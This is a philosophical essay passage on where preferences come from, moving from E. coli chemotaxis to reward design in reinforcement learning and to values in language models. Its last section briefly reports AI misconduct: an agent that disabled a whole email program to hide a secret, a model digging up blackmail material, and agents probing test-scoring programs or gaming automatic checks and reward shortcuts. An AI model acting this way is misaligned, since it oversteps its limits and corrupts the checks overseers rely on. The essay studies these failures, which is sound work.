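Hazelbauer (2012), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describes the chemistry behind this. *E. coli* has five kinds of receptor, which are proteins that extend through the cell's membrane. They control its movement as follows:

1. When no attractant is attached to them, the receptors keep an enzyme called CheA active.
2. CheA passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY.
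3. CheY carrying a phosphate group attaches to the motor of a flagellum and makes it turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles.
4. When an attractant attaches to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, fewer CheY molecules carry phosphate, and the cell keeps running.
5. Another enzyme, CheR, then adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors. This brings CheA back to its earlier level of activity, even if the attractant is still there. When the concentration falls, the enzyme CheB removes the tags.

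The tagging lags about four seconds behind the rest of the signalling, so the attractant on the receptors reflects the current concentration, while the methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds ago. The difference determines whether the cell tumbles more or less than usual. Segall and colleagues tested mutants that could not add or remove methyl groups normally. The mutants gave the past second about the same weight as normal cells do, but did not compare it with the seconds before.

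Nothing in this chain is a premise or a conclusion. The bacterium also needs very little processing to separate what is relevant from what is not. Dennett's robot R2D1 had to work out each implication before it could ignore it, but *E. coli* ignores most of the world because it has no way to detect most of it. As a result, it can swim past something useful for which it has no receptor.

### Receptors as substitutes for natural selection

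In evolutionary terms, the cell's receptors do in advance some of what natural selection would otherwise do by killing cells. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors. Heylighen's example is the sense of taste. If animals lacked it, many would die from eating poisonous berries, and selection would favour those that happened to avoid them. An animal that tastes the berry's bitterness spits it out and survives. Likewise, a cell swimming away from food tumbles and tries another direction long before it starves.

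Nobody had to design the link between the bacterium's receptors and its motor. Suppose that by chance it works slightly better in one cell in a million, so that cells of this type leave 1% more descendants each generation. They will make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, because 1.01 multiplied by itself that many times is about a million. If the cells divide once an hour, this takes less than two months.

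Heylighen thinks the membrane was an even earlier selector, because it lets some molecules into the cell and keeps others out. Selectors that evolved later tend to respond to more distant signs of harm. Pain makes an animal pull its foot out of a thorn bush, for example, but an animal that can see the bush and imagine the pain can avoid it. Any of these selectors can be wrong. A taste for sweetness, for instance, can lead an animal to eat poisonous fruit. Natural selection removes a selector only if it does more harm than good over many generations.

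This can stop the regress of criteria, because the animal inherited taste from ancestors that did well with it and doesn't need a further criterion for choosing it. But natural selection has no preference for the survivors. It explains why so many cells swim towards sugar, and someone could accept that explanation and still ask why sugar is good for a cell.

### Value from self-production

The enactive explanation, mainly from the biologist Francisco Varela and his followers, starts with what a cell is. Varela and Humberto Maturana called a living system autopoietic, or self-producing, because it continually makes its own components. Enzymes speed up the reactions that make new enzymes and build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that a candle flame needs a constant supply of fuel,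 as a cell does, but does not make its own parts in this way.

A cell's existence is also precarious, because it falls apart if the process stops for long enough, whereas a stone does not have to do anything to remain a stone. Some conditions help a cell continue and others do not, which gives it a minimal standard that no outsider has set. Jaeger and colleagues state this standard as "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". Varela used the example of bacteria in a sucrose gradient. Sucrose has the same structure whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only for a cell that can use it.

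Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works in the same tradition, argued in 2005 that self-production is not enough, because it is all or nothing. A cell with an hour's supply of energy and a cell with a minute's supply both produce themselves, so by that standard they are doing equally well. Self-production also does not explain why a cell would act before its supply ran out. Di Paolo therefore added a requirement he called adaptivity. The system must be able to register whether it is getting closer to the limits of what it can survive, and change what it is doing accordingly. With adaptivity, things can go better or worse for the system while it is still alive, which is the kind of slope described for Anna and Ben.

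Some mutant bacteria from Julius Adler's laboratory illustrate this point well. Adler, a biochemist, began the modern study of bacterial chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals). *E. coli* placed in the middle of a plate of soft agar use up the food around them, which creates a gradient that they follow outwards, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Adler (2025). Hazelbauer describes how Adler's student John Armstrong took the cells that had stayed in the middle, put them on a fresh plate and repeated this several times, until he had bacteria that could swim and had no other defects but did not respond to any attractant.

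Like Ben, these mutants were indifferent to a sugar gradient. They were producing themselves and would have died without food, but this did not make them swim towards it. They are not counterexamples to Di Paolo, because they presumably still regulated many processes inside the cell. Armstrong had also reversed the usual direction of selection by keeping only the cells that did not swim towards food.

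### Swimming towards useless sugar

In 1969 Adler tested whether *E. coli* swims towards a sugar because it is benefiting from the sugar. His laboratory used a method from the 1880s, putting a thin glass tube of a chemical into a suspension of bacteria and measuring how many swam in. Hazelbauer reports that the bacteria swam towards chemicals that resembled the sugar galactose but that they could not metabolise (use for energy or building material). Mutants that could not metabolise galactose itself still swam towards it. Adler also found that some chemicals the bacteria metabolised extensively did not attract them. In Hazelbauer's words, the response was "independent of benefit".

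This is what one would expect of a vicarious selector. The receptor responds to molecules of a certain shape, so a useless molecule of that shape can trigger it, much as saccharin triggers a sweet taste. If the cell has a preference at all, it is for rising concentrations of such molecules, not for food or survival. Survival explains why the cell has the receptor, but no part of the mechanism represents survival as a goal. The cell's pursuit of galactose does not depend on any further aim, though a biologist may call it a means to staying alive.

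Adler's results are a problem for the enactive explanation only if it claims that cells detect how a chemical affects their self-production. Its defenders can make the weaker claim that this effect makes a chemical good or bad for the cell, however the cell detects the chemical. The experiments don't test that claim, because they show only what the cell responds to. Defenders can then say that a cell swimming towards a useless sugar is making a mistake, because the sugar does nothing to keep it alive.

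Other bacteria behave differently. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) contrasts Adler's findings with later ones on *Azospirillum brasilense*.

| | *E. coli* in Adler's experiments | *Azospirillum brasilense* |
|---|---|---|
| Useless chemicals that resemble a food | Some attract it | They do not attract it |
| A food that the cell has become unable to metabolise | Can still attract it | No longer attracts it |
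| An attractant, when the cell already has other food | Still attracts it | Does not attract it |

Even *E. coli* is more sensitive to benefit than Adler thought. He reported that glycerol, which the bacteria metabolise extensively, did not attract them, but Igor Zhulin and colleagues later saw *E. coli* swim towards similar amounts of it. The bacteria must also use oxygen to be attracted to it. So *E. coli* seems to respond partly to particular molecules and partly to how well its metabolism is working.

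### A simulated cell without receptors

Egbert and colleagues built a computer model to find out how much a cell could do by responding only to its metabolism. Each simulated cell takes in a material and a source of energy and turns them into a catalyst, which speeds up the same reaction and gradually breaks down. The more catalyst a cell contains, the more likely it is to tumble. A hungry cell has little catalyst and wanders at random, while a well-fed one tumbles so often that it stays where it is. This lets the cell find food and remain near it without comparing present conditions with past ones.

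The researchers spread 100 of these cells evenly over a square, and the cells gathered around the food. When a second food was available everywhere, the cells stayed where they started. When the researchers put two foods in different corners and added a chemical that made one unusable, the cells left that food and kept gathering at the other. They also moved away from a toxin, although they had no receptor for it. In another experiment, food on the right of the square did not attract the cells until they had wandered through a strip on the left and picked up an ingredient they needed to use it.

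A cell of this kind can respond sensibly to chemicals that neither it nor its ancestors have met. Egbert and colleagues imagine two substances that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. Their cell would stay where it found both and leave where it found only one. A cell relying on receptors would need to evolve special machinery to do this.

The model shows that the mechanism is possible, and its designers claim no more than that. Its cells use no energy to swim and never use up the food, and the researchers set the reaction rates by hand, partly to produce the behaviour they were interested in. In real cells, fumarate, which is made during metabolism, might play the part of the catalyst. It increases the chance that a flagellum turns clockwise, but in 2010 nobody had tested whether it guides *E. coli* in this way.

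The researchers also chose to have more catalyst cause more tumbling. If they had chosen to have it cause less, the cells would have stayed where they were starving and swum away from where they were well fed. The cells would have had the same reactions and been just as precarious, but they would have gathered in the worst parts of the square. So a cell's metabolism can reflect how well the cell is doing without making it move in the right direction.

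In real bacteria, natural selection presumably set the direction of swimming, because cells that swam the wrong way left few descendants. The two explanations therefore complement each other, since self-production explains why sugar is good for the cell and selection explains why the cell swims towards it. Heylighen combines them in roughly this way, tracing value to autopoiesis and treating vicarious selectors as the means by which organisms act on it.

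Real cells may need both kinds of sensitivity too. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, showed in a similar model that cells responding only to their surroundings or only to their metabolism fail to prolong their survival in some situations. A simple switch was enough to combine the two responses. Animals have something comparable in hunger, which depends on what the body lacks, and taste, which gives some warning about a berry before the animal digests it.

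### Whether an algorithm could do the same

Jaeger and colleagues, who include John Vervaeke, draw a much stronger conclusion from cases like this. They argue that every organism, down to the simplest bacterium, turns ill-defined problems into well-defined ones, and that no algorithm can fully capture how it does so. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To solve a problem by following rules, a system needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a set of features to take into account.
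2. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter to an organism, and those features have no property in common.
3. An algorithm can work only within a framework that someone has given it.
4. Using an algorithm to choose the framework would be another problem, which would need its own framework, and so on without end.
5. Organisms do get from vague situations to definite problems.
6. So the way they do this is not algorithmic.

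For *E. coli*, step 5 is true of the species more than of the individual. Each cell inherits its receptors and their connection to the motor, so the problem is already well defined when the cell comes into existence. Jaeger and colleagues describe the cell's response as an "evolved automatism", the product of trial and error over countless generations. That is a good explanation of how the regress in step 4 stops. But a program can also start with a framework it did not choose, whether written by a programmer or produced by selection. The regress shows that no system, whether cell or program, can choose its whole framework by following rules.

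Step 2 does not close the gap. If relevant features have nothing in common, nobody can write a general definition of relevance, but a program does not need one to work well in most situations. The rule "tumble less when the reading rises" works in a pond, a gut or a glass dish, and a programmer could write it without describing any of them. The rule will sometimes fail, but *E. coli* also fails when it swims towards useless sugar. Requiring a complete theory of relevance from an algorithm is unfair when an organism only has to survive.

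Jaeger and colleagues compare their argument to Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program could list leaves some true statements unprovable. To conclude from this that organisms differ from algorithms, they would have to show that organisms escape some comparable limit, and a bacterium that finds sugar most of the time does not show this.

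They also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who claimed to have proved that no algorithmic model can completely describe a system whose productive parts, such as enzymes, all come from within it. If his proof is sound, it supports their conclusion without step 5. But Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in 2006 that the proof is wrong. Aloisius Louie, who has developed Rosen's theory, defended it the next year, so it is too contested to settle the matter.

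Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can imitate parts of what an organism does, and swimming up a gradient seems to be one of them. Dennis Bray's group simulated it in molecular detail and, according to Egbert and colleagues, predicted real behaviour with unprecedented accuracy. Some things were still unexplained in 2010, such as how five types of receptor produce suitable responses to about 50 chemicals, but that is not evidence that no algorithm could reproduce them.

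They argue more convincingly that an ordinary program has nothing at stake. When a simulated cell starves, the computer running it is unharmed. This would be true even if every movement of a real cell were computable, just as a computer can calculate a planet's orbit without being pulled towards the sun. So someone can hold that value requires a system that has to keep itself going, and still accept that an algorithm could describe everything such a system does.

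### Thermostats, duplicates and feelings

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room gets cold and off when it gets warm, but few people think warmth is good for the thermostat. *E. coli* also corrects deviations when its methyl groups return CheA to its usual activity. Such correction is therefore not enough for value. On the evolutionary account, the thermostat's purpose comes from the people who made it. On the enactive account, the thermostat has nothing to gain, because it does not produce itself and lasts as well in a cold room as in a warm one.

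But if the thermostat were in a mountain hut where frost would crack its casing, it would prevent its own destruction by turning on the heating. Jaeger and colleagues would presumably still deny that warmth is good for it, since it makes none of its own parts. They would then need to explain why making one's parts matters so much more than protecting them. Laboratories keep *E. coli* in freezers for years and thaw it when they need it, so the explanation can't be that a cell dies when it stops, while a thermostat can start again after years switched off.

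Another objection applies mainly to the evolutionary account. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by coincidence, an exact copy of him. Suppose the lightning produced an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell instead. The copy would swim towards sugar and divide, but its receptors would have no evolutionary history. If a receptor's function is whatever selection favoured it for, the copy's receptors have no function, and a damaged one is not malfunctioning. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who defines functions by their history, accepts this kind of consequence.

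On the enactive account, sugar is good for the copy from the start because the copy will die without food, which is a more natural answer. A defender of the evolutionary account can accept this and still be right about how real bacteria came to swim towards sugar, since none of them came from a lightning strike.

Neither account shows that anything matters to the cell. Anderson (2017), in *The Role of Valence in Intentionality*, discusses a robot that the philosopher William Robinson imagined in 1992. The robot can fetch a prescription by finding a map, taking the right buses and paying the pharmacist. Robinson thinks that its words refer to the pharmacy and the prescription. But he allows that in one sense it does not understand them, because without sensations or feelings its actions "ultimately have no point for it". Anderson goes further and explores the idea that a system without pleasant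 or unpleasant experiences cannot have beliefs at all.

Even without going that far, one can doubt that a bacterium cares about sugar. Water is good for a tree because the tree will die without it, but most people would hesitate to say that the tree minds a drought. Jaeger and colleagues insist that a bacterium is not aware of what it is doing. If having a preference requires some kind of feeling, then *E. coli* has no preferences, and a starving cell does not have a problem in the way that someone with a leaking roof does. Natural selection would then have built a mechanism that sorts conditions into better and worse long before there was anyone to care about the difference. If a preference is only a reliable tendency to bring about some outcomes and avoid others, *E. coli* has a simple one, but then it is hard to deny that the thermostat has one too.

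## Simulated agents: where a good reward function comes from

It is hard to say what a bacterium prefers, or whether it prefers anything. A simulated agent's value landscape is easier to inspect, because a researcher either wrote it down or set up the process that produced it.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward, which is assigned by a rule called the reward function. It learns which actions bring the most total reward, usually counting later rewards for slightly less than earlier ones. An agent can learn that a lever brings food, or that a light comes on just before the food does, but it does not choose how much food is worth. The learning algorithm works the same way whatever the reward function is and wherever it came from. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh,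 Lewis and Barto (2009) call this a strength, but also a weakness because it postpones the question of why an animal finds some things rewarding.

### Searching for a reward function

Singh and his colleagues separate reward from fitness. Reward is what the agent learns from. Fitness is a score for the agent's whole life, and the agent never receives it. They look for the best reward function as follows:

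1. Fix a learning agent, a set R of candidate reward functions and a range of environments.
2. Pick a candidate r and draw an environment at random.
3. Let the agent live there, learning from r, and record its history h.
4. Calculate the fitness F(h) of that history.
5. Repeat this in many environments and take the average.
6. Do the same for every other candidate, and keep the one with the highest average.

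In symbols, the best reward function r* is the member of R that maximises E[F(h)], where E is the average over environments and over chance events within a life. Finding r* is the optimal reward problem, which is also the title of Jonathan Sorg's 2011 dissertation.

### The hungry-thirsty world

In the best-known experiment, the agent lives on a six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. There are 12 possible placements, and the placement stays the same throughout an agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating relieves hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, thirst has a 0.1 chance of returning at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat.

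Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to it directly.

A candidate reward function gives one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 3,240 of them, with values between −1 and 1. This one won:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04, from −0.01 to −0.05. Every candidate reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalized thirst.

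The bottom row gives a higher reward for having eaten when thirsty. This looks odd, but the number has little effect because thirst returns at the moment of eating only about one time in ten. This kind of search keeps whatever combination of values scores best, including values that barely affect the score.

Fitness peaks at a penalty of 0.04 and falls off quickly on either side. With some other reward functions, the agents spent far more of their lives free of thirst but did not eat often enough. People find it hard to find such a narrow range by hand. Earlier work had found that practitioners struggle with reward design in this world, so *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used a modified version of it to test ways of helping them choose a reward function that fits someone else's preferences.

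### Why the best reward function includes thirst

An agent rewarded only for eating could learn to drink, because drinking helps it to eat, but it learns this slowly.

The agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. After each action, the agent adjusts its estimate for that action, using the reward and its current estimate for the state it has reached. Suppose the food is eight moves from the water and only eating brings a reward. The first meal raises the estimate for eating. A later trip raises the estimate for the last move before the meal, and another trip raises it for the move before that. Drinking gets no credit until about the tenth trip. Many trips also fail, since the chance of staying free of thirst for eight steps is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If thirst carries a penalty, drinking ends the penalty, so the agent learns the value of water almost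 at once.

The negative rewards also lead the agent to explore. Its estimates of each action's value all start close to zero. If it receives a small negative reward at every step when it is hungry, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't.

Water contributes to fitness only by helping the agent get food. But the agent comes closer to valuing water for its own sake, because its reward function also depends on thirst. If someone took away the food, the agent would still get more reward by drinking. An agent rewarded only for eating would then have no reason to drink, and would eventually stop.

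A second experiment gave similar results for behaviour resembling play. Each environment had two boxes, and in one version they contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 candidate reward functions gave a hungry agent slightly more reward when a box was half open than when it was shut. The agent therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty, and was ready when the food appeared.

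### A better planner needs fewer rewards

The benefit of these extra rewards depends on how limited the learner is. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues placed a simulated bird in a world of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It plans using a model of the world built from experience, but the model doesn't record which corridors the bird has just checked.

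The researchers considered reward functions with two parts, one for eating and one for doing things the bird had not done recently. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on doing something new | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes score the same | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

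The bird rewarded only for eating does worst, because its faulty model leads it to expect food where there is none and it gets stuck. A bird with a flat value landscape, like Ben's, moves at random and sometimes finds worms. So an agent can have exactly the same goal as its designer and still do far worse than an agent with no goal.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Eight steps are enough to reach the food from any position, and at a planning depth of eight or more, no reward function did better than rewarding only eating. At depth zero the bird acted randomly whatever its rewards were, so the extra rewards helped only at the depths in between.

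The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had made a similar point about people. If our ancestors had fully understood how the world works, they would have done best, in evolutionary terms, by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible. Because their understanding was incomplete, they did better by also wanting food and sex.

These results give some support to the view that intelligence can supply values. A good enough planner rewarded only for worms can work out that it should search the corridors, whereas a poor one needs a separate reward for novelty. Intelligence in the narrow sense can therefore replace many final preferences with instrumental ones. It cannot replace all of them, because a planner of any depth has no basis for choosing between plans if all outcomes score the same.

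### Reward as a return to balance

Singh and his colleagues leave the form of the reward function open. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes one for animals based on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. The physiologist Claude Bernard described this process in the nineteenth century, and Walter Cannon named it in the 1920s. Ross Ashby later used the term "essential variables" for the quantities an organism must keep within limits to survive. Keramati and Gutkin draw more directly on the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in 1943 that animals learn to do whatever reduces their bodily needs.

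In their theory, each quantity has a set point, which is its ideal level. The animal's drive D measures how far its body is from all the set points together:

D = (Σ |set point − actual level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here n and m control how steeply the drive rises with distance. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose an animal drinks six units of water. If water is its only need, its drive is the distance from the set point when n = m = 1, and the square of that distance when n = 4 and m = 2.

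| Shortage before drinking | State afterwards | Reward if drive is distance | Reward if drive is distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 4 units short | 10 − 4 = 6 | 100 − 16 = 84 |
| 6 units | at the set point | 6 − 0 = 6 | 36 − 0 = 36 |
| 2 units | 4 units over | 2 − 4 = −2 | 4 − 16 = −12 |

The same water is a reward for the thirsty animal and a punishment for the one that was only two units short. Keramati and Gutkin prefer values like those in the last column, partly because water is then worth more to a thirstier animal.

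They also prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward keeps its body as close to the set points as it can. Call the drive at successive steps D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, and let each step of delay multiply a reward by γ, a number below 1. The total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, so it can increase the total only by making the later drives smaller. If γ were 1, the last part would vanish, and an animal that ended up at its set points would get the same total whether it drank at once or nearly died of thirst first. Discounting the future, which is often treated as a weakness, therefore gives the animal a reason to drink sooner.

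Keramati and Gutkin try to avoid the circular account in which animals seek rewards and rewards are whatever animals seek. They start from bodily stability, which a physiologist can measure. But their theory takes the set points as given, and they suggest that evolution fixes them. The theory therefore complements the optimal reward problem, since it describes what a reward function might look like and the optimal reward problem describes how a process could arrive at one. The fit is incomplete, because someone who thought only about bodily needs might have guessed that the agent in the grid should mind thirst, but not that the bird should seek novelty. Keramati and Gutkin admit that their theory does not cover novelty or company, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young.

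*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends the theory to agents with partners. Each agent regulates its own internal state, and in one condition it can also observe its partner's. Its reward is still a reduction in its own drive, so knowing that its partner is starving gives it no reason to share food unless sharing also improves its own state. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes using estimates of an artificial agent's internal state both to reward it and to control how it learns.

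### Relief without the benefit

An animal's reward often depends on an estimate of what its body will gain. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories, and why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to work for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. Taste is one of Campbell's vicarious selectors, and it can indicate a gain that the body does not get.

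Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when an artificial agent can relieve its needs directly. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It got rewards for reaching the goal and for satisfying its needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs. When Metoyer added an action that set all three needs to zero, they learned it in 2 of 80.

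Solving the task still earned more than anything else the agents could do. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, by the same algebra as in Keramati and Gutkin's proof. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and in each found a way to solve the task, using the shortcut once or twice, that earned at least 1.46. But the agents mostly ended up acting almost at random. Subtracting 0.1 from their reward for each use of the shortcut was enough for them to learn the task in every run.

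So a reward function that would be harmless for a perfect learner ruined a real one, which is another reason to judge reward functions by what an actual learner does with them, as Singh and his colleagues do. But a search can reject a reward function only for faults that show up during the search. A sequel, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), searched for the best settings of four such needs, then gave agents with the winning settings a free reset action that the search had not included. The reward failed once the agents had this shortcut. Natural selection has the same limitation, since our distant ancestors never encountered saccharin.

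### Sloman's motives without rewards

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman thinks all these theories leave out a class of motives. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he argued that an agent's architecture, the way its parts are organised, can trigger a motive without any expected reward. He suggests that some reflexes produce goals, just as the blink reflex produces a movement. For example, a toddler who sees a jar might acquire the goal of getting the lid off, and then pull, twist and fetch an adult. Such a reflex could have spread because children who meddled with things learned something useful. The child doesn't know this and need not expect to enjoy the open jar.

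One can describe any behaviour as earning a high reward by inventing a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. So the reply that the toddler's reward function gives a high score to open jars is interesting only if the child has a reward signal that shapes what it learns.

Experiments cited by Singh, Lewis and colleagues give some evidence of such a signal in cases like this. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and rats crossed electrified grids to explore. Things that an animal has learned to like because they came with food lose their appeal when the food stops, but exploring does not. That fits a built-in reward and a built-in trigger equally well. The bar-pressing is better evidence for reward, because the chance to look out strengthened an action that had nothing to do with looking. Sloman could still say that the monkeys had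 the goal of looking out and learned that pressing the bar achieved it.

Both mechanisms may exist, and one may have led to the other. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that learning from reward came first and that mutations then let other kinds of information influence learning. Selection kept the mutations that helped, and the species came to rely less on reward.

If Sloman is right, reward functions are not the only source of motives, but this hardly affects the argument about preferences. The toddler did not reason its way to wanting the lid off. When a jar and a biscuit trigger two goals at once, something has to determine which one the child pursues, and even a fixed order of priority would be a simple value landscape.

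### Who chose the fitness measure

The search in the hungry-thirsty world tried the candidate reward functions and kept the best, without foresight or any account of why thirst should matter. So a process that does not understand a problem can still produce a value landscape suited to that problem.

But the researchers had made two important choices beforehand. They let the reward function depend on thirst. If every candidate had distinguished only hungry from not hungry, no penalty for thirst could have emerged. They also decided that the search would count steps without hunger. Had it counted steps without thirst, it would have picked a different winner from the same 3,240 candidates, probably one whose agent never left the water. This is the regress of criteria again, since the agent's criterion came from a search whose own criterion came from the researchers, much as the task reward in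 *Absolute Zero* came from its designers.

Some simulations come closer to nature by leaving out the fitness score. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), agents inherit the weights in their reward functions and learn from the resulting rewards during their lives. They lose energy by moving and gain it by eating. An agent dies when its energy falls below zero, or at random with a probability that depends on its age and energy. Some reward functions become common because the agents that have them live long enough to reproduce. The researchers still wrote the rules for birth, death and food, and different rules would have favored different weights.

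Nobody wrote the rules in nature either. Natural selection does not use survival, or anything else, as a criterion. Waves can sort the pebbles on a beach by size although nobody chose a sieve, and biologists' talk of fitness likewise describes which organisms leave descendants. A researcher's fitness measure, by contrast, can be mistaken. Singh and his colleagues count meals as a stand-in for offspring, and if well-fed agents turned out to be infertile, they would have counted the wrong thing. No such mistake is possible in natural selection, because nothing is being measured, so the regress ends there.

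Natural selection could produce a sloped reward function from a flat one. Suppose every bird starts with a flat reward function, moves at random and eats about 60 worms, and birds that eat more leave more offspring. A mutant with the best weights would eat nearly seven times as much, and its descendants would soon take over. Each bird keeps the reward function it was born with, and the population changes without any bird reasoning its way from Ben's scores to Anna's.

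## Language models: values learned from human text

A language model asked about a leaking roof will usually suggest a tarpaulin and will not suggest burning the house down, even though nobody wrote out a value landscape for it and natural selection did not give it one. Heylighen argued in August 2026 that a model can answer this way because it learned what matters to people from the same text it learned about roofs from.

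### Choosing the next word

A language model is a neural network that developers train on billions of documents to predict how a text continues. To answer a question, it picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

Heylighen thinks this is how language models avoid the general frame problem, the difficulty of ignoring what is irrelevant without first examining it. If an answer has 500 words and the vocabulary has 10,000, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, too many for any computer to score. A model that chooses one word at a time scores 10,000 options 500 times, or five million in total. These scores are useful because the model has learned which words tend to follow in similar contexts. A mechanism called attention gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most for the next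 one, so if the owner of the roof mentioned her budget an hour ago, it can still affect the answer.

Heylighen treats the probabilities a language model assigns to continuations as vicarious selectors, like an animal's sense of taste. In his example, a model given the prompt "Killing innocent people is" is likely to write "morally wrong" and practically certain not to write "a type of motor sport", because people hardly ever write that. The same probabilities count against both false continuations and ones that readers would find unacceptable. He concludes that knowledge and values are not separate in a language model, so Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which treats the two as independent, does not apply to it.

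But Heylighen denies that a language model has goals of its own. It is not autopoietic, since it makes none of its own components and does nothing to restore its power if the supply fails. He calls it "allotelic", meaning that its goals come from someone else, usually the user. It can set subgoals, but only to do what the user asked. In his terms, it has "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values".

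### The paperclip factory

Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything, including people, into them. Heylighen asks what a language model would do if a user asked it to design a system that maximises paperclip production. It would write a plan by combining what it has learned about machinery, materials and manufacturing. Even if it could invent a molecular process that also turned living tissue into paperclips, Heylighen says, it would never suggest feeding people into the factory, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. The goal of making paperclips determines every step Bostrom's machine takes, but each step in a language model's plan also has to be something a sensible engineer might write.

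That is a fair description of how a chatbot would answer the request. But Heylighen puts the probability of the gruesome suggestion at zero, except possibly for models trained on commentaries about Bostrom's story. The exception matters more than he suggests, because people write a lot about things they disapprove of. Suppose that 1,000 training documents contain the words "killing innocent people is". In 990 of them the author condemns it, and the other ten are novels in which a warlord approves of it. Given only those words, the model should assign approval a probability of about 1%. If the prompt begins "The warlord laughed and said", nearly all the documents that fit are the novels, and approval becomes likely. The model's training is the same in both cases. It has learned which values go with which speaker, and something else has to determine which speaker it imitates.

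Generating many plans can also turn up improbable steps. If a model proposes a terrible plan once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of getting at least one in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A person reading the plans would throw it out, but a program that kept whichever plan was expected to produce the most paperclips might choose it.

Heylighen himself says that a model trying to save a user's job might dig up material to blackmail the user's boss, and he recommends training models to refuse such things. That is sensible advice, but it would be unnecessary if learned plausibility already excluded blackmail. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that was trying to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. The researchers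 had set out to provoke failures, but the step still counts against the claim that learned plausibility excludes anything a sensible person would reject.

In a long task, each step only has to be plausible given the steps before it. An agent may look up how a test works, then look for the program that scores it, then try to open that program, which would have seemed absurd as a first step.

### Text, feedback and prompts

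A language model's sense of what matters has three sources, and Heylighen's argument fits some better than others. The table shows what each might contribute when the owner of the leaking roof asks for help.

| Source | How it affects the model | What it might contribute to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Developers adjust the model until it predicts human documents well | Ladders, tarpaulins and slates matter, the colour of the ladder does not, and people want to avoid falling |
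| Human feedback or another reward | Developers adjust the model further towards answers that score well | The answer is polite, lists the steps in order and warns against climbing in the rain |
| Prompt | It changes what the model is responding to, but leaves the trained network as it was | The bedroom has to stay dry until Saturday, for less than £50 |

The training text supplies most of a model's knowledge of what is relevant to what. It also supplies values, but these belong to many different writers and characters, including a warlord in a novel. Training on feedback then makes the model much more likely to speak like some of them than others. Heylighen describes this as selection for usefulness and expects it to make models submissive and inclined to flatter. He adds that chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions, so feedback that rewards pleasing people can conflict with values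 found in the text.

A reward can come from an automatic check instead of from people. In *Absolute Zero*, for example, a computer checked the model's answers by running code. Such a reward depends only on whether the answer passes, so if a model finds an unacceptable way to pass, the reward makes the model more likely to use it again. Heylighen's argument is therefore most convincing for a model that has learned from text and from people's approval, and weaker for an agent that has had a lot of further training on getting results.

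The prompt supplies the immediate goal, as he says, but the user is often not its only source. A company that offers a chatbot usually adds its own instructions, and an agent also reads web pages and messages from strangers. All of these become text for the model to continue.

### Can intelligence and values come apart?

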